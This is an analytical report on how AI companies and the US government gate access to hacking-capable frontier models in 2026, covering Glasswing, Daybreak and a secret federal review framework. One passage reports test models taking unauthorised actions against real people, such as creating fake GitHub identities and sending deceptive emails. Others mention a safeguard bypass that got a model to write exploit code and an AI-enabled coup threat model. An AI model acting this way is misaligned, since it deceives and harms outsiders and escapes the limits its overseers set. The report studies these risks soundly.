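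Structured access means letting chosen users work with a model under conditions, without giving them the model. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let people use the tool over the internet. The developer can then choose its users, monitor them and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It also has to stop users from altering or reproducing the model, since it couldn't enforce those rules on a copy.

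Shevlane doubted that developers could get the same control by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot without the final piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about what it might write. Determined users could find a substitute for the missing code online, while those who respected the researchers' decision couldn't generate any text.

His main example of structured access was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only to approved users through an online interface. He noted that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial. He also addressed the objection that structured access gives too much power to developers, who have an interest in selling their services. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, or that a shared platform could host many companies' models and employ experts to decide who gets access to what.

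### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. A request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from an attacker, so a model that refuses all such requests hinders legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) proposed checking who users were and relaxing restrictions for those the company trusted. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first companies to join, including Bank of America, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Goldman Sachs. OpenAI also gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to evaluators in the American and British governments.

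The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, while Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks to test a system. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan and a physical security key. Organisations go through a business identity check, after which OpenAI runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks", according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Access to the newest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval in addition to Red.

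OpenAI says it weighs an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is vague enough to justify almost any choice. Buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee admission. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. Security companies that want to build this access into their products must join a separate partner programme.

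Refused applicants have little recourse. Some can try the identity check again, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. When OpenAI found an error in its verification process, it removed the affected people's access, apologised, and made them reapply with no guarantee of regaining it.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to release the model generally. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to eleven launch partners: the technology giants Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon (through its cloud business); the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and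 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic promised the partners up to $100 million of free use. After that they would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most it could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements.

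Since October, outsiders have applied through a programme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
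| Specialized Access | Attacks to test systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for the top tier. Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review for current models.

Anthropic gives more reasons for refusal than OpenAI. It considers what an organisation does, whether its identity can be verified, and whether a foreign government could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, though this is not a ban, as the NSA has reportedly used Mythos. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

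Neither company's published terms mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. A firm that the NRC or the FDA turns down can at least ask a court to check whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons.

### Testing the safety case

The case for restricting Mythos is that its hacking skill can help both attackers and defenders, so defenders should get it first and use the time to fix their software. That makes sense only if Mythos is much better at hacking than the models attackers can already use, attackers can't get an equal one soon, and defenders fix the flaws.

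In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks to estimate how far ahead of the trend Mythos was. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute also judged Mythos a step up.

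Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, reports of high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

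Schneier's point doesn't defeat the case for restriction, because attackers need working attacks, and the evidence of a jump is strongest there. But the lead was always going to be short. In June Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Later that month, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that models anyone can download were improving so fast that restrictions on Mythos hardly mattered.

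### What happened to the flaws

Anthropic publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
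| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The number reported includes 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without the outside review.

The security company VulnCheck reached a harsher result in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It divided the 217 findings labeled "fixed" in Anthropic's more detailed ledger by all 37,966 findings, which gives a rate of 0.6%. That is a poor measure of what maintainers did, because nobody had told them about most of the findings. By Anthropic's own count, 12% of the flaws it had reported were patched.

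The two counts also disagree about the recent trend. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger since its previous analysis, while Anthropic's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, had already pointed out the mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He also found that Claude overstated the danger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% that severe. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest too, but anyone can check its figures against the ledger.

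Even Anthropic's more favourable count leaves a large backlog. Patches arrived at roughly 90 a month between late August and early November. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to deal with the other 4,458 reported findings, although some will turn out to be false alarms. Human checking is a large part of the delay. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

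These figures leave out the partners' own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, notes that flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software never appear in the ledger. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Large companies with paid security staff may have used the head start well, while volunteers fell behind. Restricting Mythos in April was reasonable given its skill at building attacks, but seven months later most of the benefit in open-source software had not arrived.

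### Customers as partners

A gatekeeper that sells access has a reason to favour good customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first Glasswing partners and also offer Mythos through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It adds that selective access lets both companies make money from their strongest models while they consider going public.

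A neutral gatekeeper would probably have chosen Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft too, because they run much of the world's software. The June expansion to water and power suppliers also fits a public purpose better than a search for the biggest spenders.

The choice of security vendors is harder to judge. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's early lists, and they compete with hundreds of firms that were not. Admission itself has commercial value. Elisity, a network security company, advertises that it was the first in its field to announce passing Anthropic's review.

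Anthropic's later rules are clearer but still favour established firms. A company that tests customers' security can get Red Team Access by showing a recognised credential. A smaller firm without one must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a report or reference from a recent job. These requirements are sensible ways to screen out criminals, and Carpenter's model of the FDA showed that even an honest gatekeeper would trust a familiar firm sooner. Outsiders would need to compare the firms Anthropic admitted with similar ones it refused to tell caution from favouritism, but neither company publishes a list of refusals.

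### Keeping the best models inside

A company can also use a model that it withholds from others. If AI speeds up AI research, each month that only Anthropic's staff can use its best model helps the company pull ahead of its rivals. Anthropic could justify the delay by calling the model too dangerous to release.

The advantage seems to be real. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

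But withholding a model also costs its owner sales. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that send some risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic would have had little reason to release it so soon if it had wanted above all to keep the capability to itself. There is no public evidence that either company has invented a danger to protect its lead.

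### Competing with users

Two disputes in September 2026 raised the suspicion that AI companies learn from their users' unpublished work and then compete with them.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). OpenAI denies having seen their work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model that found the solution.

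The same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

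Neither dispute proves misuse. Rival researchers often reach the same result at about the same time, and Buckmaster's main complaint is about what OpenAI heard, which it could have heard without any AI product. But users cannot check the denials, because the companies hold the training records and the logs of who read what.

Structured access makes this problem worse, though for good reasons. Anthropic requires most members of its security programme to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. The same data could reveal flaws that members have found but not yet published. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data in cloud systems those customers control.

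The companies also compete directly with security firms. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans software for flaws and suggests patches, though it launched the product with publicly available models rather than Mythos. A member of Anthropic's programme needs separate permission to use the restricted models for customers, and can't yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves. This limit has a clear safety purpose, since those customers would get the dangerous capability without a check. If Anthropic sold such a product itself while still forbidding others to, the limit would start to look like self-dealing.

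### What outside evaluators may publish

Outsiders who test a restricted model depend on its owner for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering report. Five years later, the companies themselves still mostly decide who gets it.

In METR's November report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the report's estimate on trust.

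Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a description of how AI speeds up research could also show others how to do it. Redacting also protects the company's trade secrets, and an outsider can't tell which concern decided a particular redaction. But Anthropic did not control METR's conclusion. METR published an estimate that drew attention to the risk and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do either.

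### Promises and who can enforce them

Anthropic has set itself some limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more powerful. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

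The 14-day wait addresses the conflict over internal use by giving staff time to test a model before it helps build its successor. But two weeks is short compared with the nine weeks the public waited for a Mythos-class model. The training delay may also achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

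Anthropic's management can drop these limits as easily as it adopted them. The board could object, and employees could complain or go to the press. California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets the attorney general sue a large developer that breaks its published safety framework, but a promise in an essay isn't necessarily part of that framework. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a breach, since only Anthropic knows when a model is ready and what its staff first use it for.

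In April the company suggested that an independent body might be best suited to run projects like Glasswing in the medium term, much as Shevlane had proposed. The company still runs the access programme itself, and the US government takes part only in reviews for the top tier.

### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few people could help a small group seize control of a country, even an established democracy.

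The paper starts from the fact that nobody can take over a state alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse or warn others. AI systems that could do these people's work would weaken that protection. The danger grows if one group has far better systems than everyone else, and the paper argues that such a gap could open quickly once AI does most AI research. Company leaders or government officials could then keep the best systems to themselves, perhaps citing security, and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the military's own autonomous systems. Outsiders would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

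The size of the gap is the weakest part of the argument. Mythos was only months ahead of the trend, and Anthropic expected its rivals to catch up. A group with that lead would face opponents with fairly similar tools, and hacking skill alone wouldn't give it an army. METR's estimate makes a bigger lead more plausible, but rival companies may be speeding up just as much, which would leave the gap unchanged.

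Publishing every model would not solve the problem either. Shevlane compared AI to handcuffs, which would still benefit the police most if everyone could buy them, because only the police have the legal power to make arrests. Davidson and his co-authors recommend instead that several independent groups have access to the same capabilities. They also recommend that companies train models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties.

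Glasswing goes a small way towards the first of these, since about 200 organisations in many countries can use a Mythos model to defend themselves. But partners can't use the newer models that Anthropic may be using internally, and they can't see what Anthropic's leaders ask those models to do.

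## The US government's control of access to frontier models in 2026

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it chose the members itself. By mid-July, people familiar with the matter told reporters that membership lists like this one would need the government's approval, while the White House said companies were free to decide. The change happened over about six weeks, without a new law.

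### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review for models that are unusually good at hacking:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, develop a classified test of hacking ability. They also set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
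2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical systems.

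The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details. A draft from May had given the government up to 90 days for the review, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, secured this clause to avoid what he considered "regulatory capture" by the biggest AI companies. Stigler had described the same danger, in which large firms use a licence to keep out small ones.

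The clause limits only what that section authorises. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the voluntary steps "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". It also noted the significance of putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI.

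### The directive against Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits it wanted on how the armed forces could use its models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the dispute concerned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After contract talks broke down, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and began looking for other suppliers, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic sued.

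On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing members. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

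Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An administration official gave Axios two reasons: another company claimed to have got around the model's safeguards, and the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own national security systems. The official added that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it.

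The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is right, Amazon's report was poor evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new.

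The official's second reason doesn't depend on Amazon's report. If government systems were full of flaws that a Mythos-class model could find, it was worth having a few weeks to fix them. But American criminals could exploit those flaws too, and the letter restricted only foreigners. Commerce may simply have used the only legal power that let it act the same day.

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and on 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the episode lasted 18 days. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, advance copies of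 its threat reports, and computing power for testing and research.

Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Another developer couldn't learn from that statement what it would have to do to avoid a ban. Commerce also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

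### OpenAI's limited launch

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one that advises the president on science, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

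OpenAI complied on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Other accounts describe more government control. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that the administration would approve customers case by case, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of customers at around 20. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and defenders who need them.

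The public launch followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was right that the order required no permission. But two weeks before OpenAI limited its launch, a rival had declined a similar request and then lost the right to serve foreign customers. OpenAI had been working with the administration since before that ban, so it might have agreed anyway. Still, any company in its position would have had to consider what might happen if it refused.

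### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The White House (2026) describes its job as collecting reports of flaws, checking them, cutting duplicate scanning and telling defenders what to fix first. The clearinghouse could be very useful, since AI models were finding flaws much faster than open-source maintainers could patch them.

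The announcement doesn't mention choosing who may use AI models. Three days later, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. One of its two sources said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of those approvals. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* and Quartz (2026) repeated the story, but neither corroborates it because both relied on CNBC. The White House denied to CNBC that it approves releases and said that companies take part voluntarily.

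Anthropic's rules have since confirmed part of the story. Anthropic and the government have jointly reviewed new applicants for the company's top tier of hacking access since October. Applicants for the lower tiers deal only with Anthropic. The public record therefore supports the claim that the government helps choose the most trusted users, but not that it controls access for every customer.

### The unpublished framework

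The administration met its 1 August deadline for the testing framework but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August it went through the framework with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three sources told Axios that there were no plans to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

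Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* that a covered model must be closed, meaning its developer doesn't publish the weights. It must also have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would carry out the 30-day review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

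The limit on employees' access is useful because it would stop a company from making full use of a model internally while the government is still testing it, which no outsider could otherwise prevent. But companies were encouraged to submit models that were almost ready for release, so their staff may already have used them for months.

The administration has a reasonable argument for classifying the hacking test, because publishing it could show attackers which abilities the government fears most and let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. Neither concern justifies keeping the rules for becoming a trusted partner secret. Publishing a requirement to run a hospital network or a power grid, for example, would give an attacker no useful information. The order requires secrecy only for the test, and the administration chose to keep the rest of the framework private.

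By September, companies were competing for places on the White House's list of trusted partners without knowing its rules. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". It was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several federal agencies for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which the AI researcher and critic Marcus described as "very partly" revealing (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents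 despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The case for acting quickly

The government had good reasons to intervene in June. Mythos was clearly better at hacking than earlier models, and Anthropic expected rivals to match it within a year. Congress would probably have needed longer than that to pass a law. According to DW, officials feared that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, would use the models to find flaws in American software. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports, citing sources, that the leading companies also wanted to get tools to defenders sooner.

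The delays were short. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after the preview began, and 18 days for the controls on Fable 5 to end. A delay of that length is worthwhile if it gives defenders time to fix even one flaw that would have shut down a hospital system.

Later tests also suggested that Mythos 5, which was less restricted than Fable 5, needed careful handling. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that during tests in July, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations and GPT-5.6 Sol took two (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). These included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of what Fable 5 would do for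 an ordinary customer.

A head start is worth less when competitors are close behind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on the day of CNBC's report and matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, responded, "This is how you lose the AI race." American restrictions can't delay a Chinese model, so each later restriction needs its own estimate of how much time it would gain.

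Urgency also can't justify the secrecy that followed, because even if the government had no time to write public rules before 12 June, it had five months to write them by November.

### Political favour

The government thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had similar hacking ability, so comparing its treatment of the two companies is one test for political capture. It imposed a legal ban on Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon for months, but only made a request to OpenAI, which had signed its own contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems.

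The difference may have innocent explanations. Anthropic had already released its model and had declined to pause, while OpenAI had shown the government its model before launch. The administration also restricted OpenAI two weeks after it restricted Anthropic, and it lifted both restrictions fairly quickly. A campaign to ruin Anthropic would probably have lasted longer. Comparing only two companies isn't enough to separate the effect of politics from the effects of these other differences.

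The supply-chain designation looks more like retaliation, because it followed a disagreement over contract terms. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly uses Mythos for offensive operations. That is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic is too risky to supply the armed forces, although different parts of a large department can disagree. According to RUSI, Trump said after a G7 summit in June that the company was no longer a national security threat.

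RUSI is also concerned that the government could capture the companies. Each company negotiates alone, with no common standard to cite, and a company that has just been labelled a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Such talks can also become personal. Wingrove and Metz's sources said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role in the June negotiations and that this helped reduce friction.

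*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes two hypothetical abuses. In one, the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. In the other, the president blocks one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. No public evidence shows that either has happened, and the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders could not rule out such favours without seeing the list of partners.

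### Advantage to incumbents

One of Nolan's sources said that only a few companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

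So far, though, the burden has fallen on the leading developers, which isn't the pattern Stigler described. Anthropic and OpenAI were the two companies that lost sales in June, and many developers of less advanced models will probably never need a review. Some in the industry also lobbied for a shorter review, and OpenAI publicly opposed making government approval permanent.

The exemption for open models may be a result of lobbying in the other direction. Nvidia's staff took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who supports open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs AI models, so it gains when open models spread. But the administration had supported open models since 2025, and a review before release can't do much about Chinese models anyway. The meetings gave Huang an opportunity to influence the framework,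 but they don't prove that he did.

Favouritism is more likely in the choice of trusted partners. A security firm with early access can find flaws and build products before its competitors, and RUSI expects trusted-partner status to help it win government contracts too. The government may have good reasons for each choice, but a rejected firm can't tell whether it failed a security check or lacked political connections. The order also creates no right that the firm could enforce in court.

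### What the agencies gain

The NSA has the clearest conflict of interest. Its director decides which models are covered, and the government can get access to a covered model before anyone else outside the company. Because the NSA breaks into foreign computers, it benefits from seeing early what a model can do and which flaws the model finds. It could designate a model as covered because it wanted early access, rather than because the public needed protection.

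There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this. The order calls for "use" requirements on the government's access, which could forbid the agency from using a model under review for its own operations. Those limits belong in the framework, so the public can't check whether they exist. Gold Eagle, which the NSA helped set up, has the same problem, because a flaw that a defender reports for repair could also be useful to the agency's hackers until someone fixes it.

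Agencies may also want to avoid blame. Officials would share responsibility if they formally approved a model that criminals then used to shut down a power grid, and the developer could demand reasons if they formally refused one. By insisting that companies decide for themselves, the administration can influence a release without officially making a decision. This is convenient for officials, but it is impossible to say whether anyone designed the system for that purpose.

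Formal decisions wouldn't solve the problem on their own, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law under which courts review agencies. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says this requires a transparent, fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts". In the EU, by comparison, published law gives the AI Office powers to evaluate models.

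### November and December

On 8 November PBS News published *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report that officials at the government's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its staff had tested Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6, so they supply much of the technical evidence for decisions about access.

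The White House has a legitimate interest in test results and needs them quickly when a model is about to launch, so informal reporting isn't capture. But if staff expect political appointees to see and dislike a finding, they may soften it without being told to. The public could detect this more easily if the centre published its results before or at the same time as it sent them to the White House.

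Congress has been slow to get answers about the framework. Several senators had written to the administration about it by the time the Center for American Progress called for hearings in August. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Her FRONTIER Act was one of three major proposals before Congress in early December, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their committees could then subpoena the framework, the list of trusted partners and the names of the applicants the government turned down.

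## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. Nobody has proved that either AI gatekeeper has made a biased decision, so the last two rows show who could gain from bias.

| Gate | Who holds it | Who pays | Who gains from bias | Likelier error | Who can see mistakes | Appeal after a refusal | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
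| US licensing boards | Mostly members of the profession | Licence holders | Existing practitioners | False refusal of outsiders, false approval of bad members | Customers, in part | Usually to a state court | A federal competition case, researchers |
| Japan's reactors before 2012 | Agency in the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Government | Power companies | False approval | The agency and the companies | Court | The Fukushima accident, a parliamentary inquiry |
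| US reactors | NRC | Mostly the industry | Plant owners, or an agency avoiding blame | False approval for old plants, false refusal for new designs | Auditors and readers of its public files | Hearing, then court | A corroded reactor, auditors |
| US state secrets | Officials in each agency | Taxpayers | The agencies | False refusal | Officials with clearances | Panel or court, slowly | Files opened decades later |
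| US drugs | FDA and DEA | Companies and taxpayers | Drug companies, or agencies avoiding blame | Both at the FDA, false refusal at the DEA | Outside scientists, mainly for approved drugs | Agency, then court | Researchers, advisers who resigned, Congress |
| Encryption | NSA, with export and standards officials | Taxpayers | The NSA's codebreakers | False refusal of strong products, false approval of a weak standard | Specialists, without proof | Court, after years | Cryptographers, leaked documents |
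| AI companies' restricted models | The company | Customers and investors | The company and its partners | Unknown | The company | Reapply to the company | Nothing proved |
| US government control of frontier models | White House, Commerce, NSA | Taxpayers | Officials, the NSA, favoured firms | Unknown | Officials and the companies | No clear route | Nothing proved |

A gatekeeper's source of funding is a poor guide to how it behaves. Industry fees cover most of the NRC's budget, yet Japan's government-funded NISA tolerated longer delays from the companies it regulated than the NRC did.

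### Who has the knowledge

Regulators often depend on information from the firms they oversee. NISA relied on the utilities' tsunami and earthquake calculations, the NRC relied on FirstEnergy's account of its own reactor, and the FDA relies on trials that drug companies design and run. The US government also learns much about a new AI model from its developer, although it runs its own tests.

The other four cases differ because the gatekeepers are knowledgeable. Dentists on a licensing board know as much about dentistry as the people they judge. Officials who classify a document know what it says, the NSA knew more about codes than the businesses that used them, and an AI company knows its own model best. Hiring more experts would not have made these gatekeepers less biased, because the problem was that nobody outside knew enough to check them.

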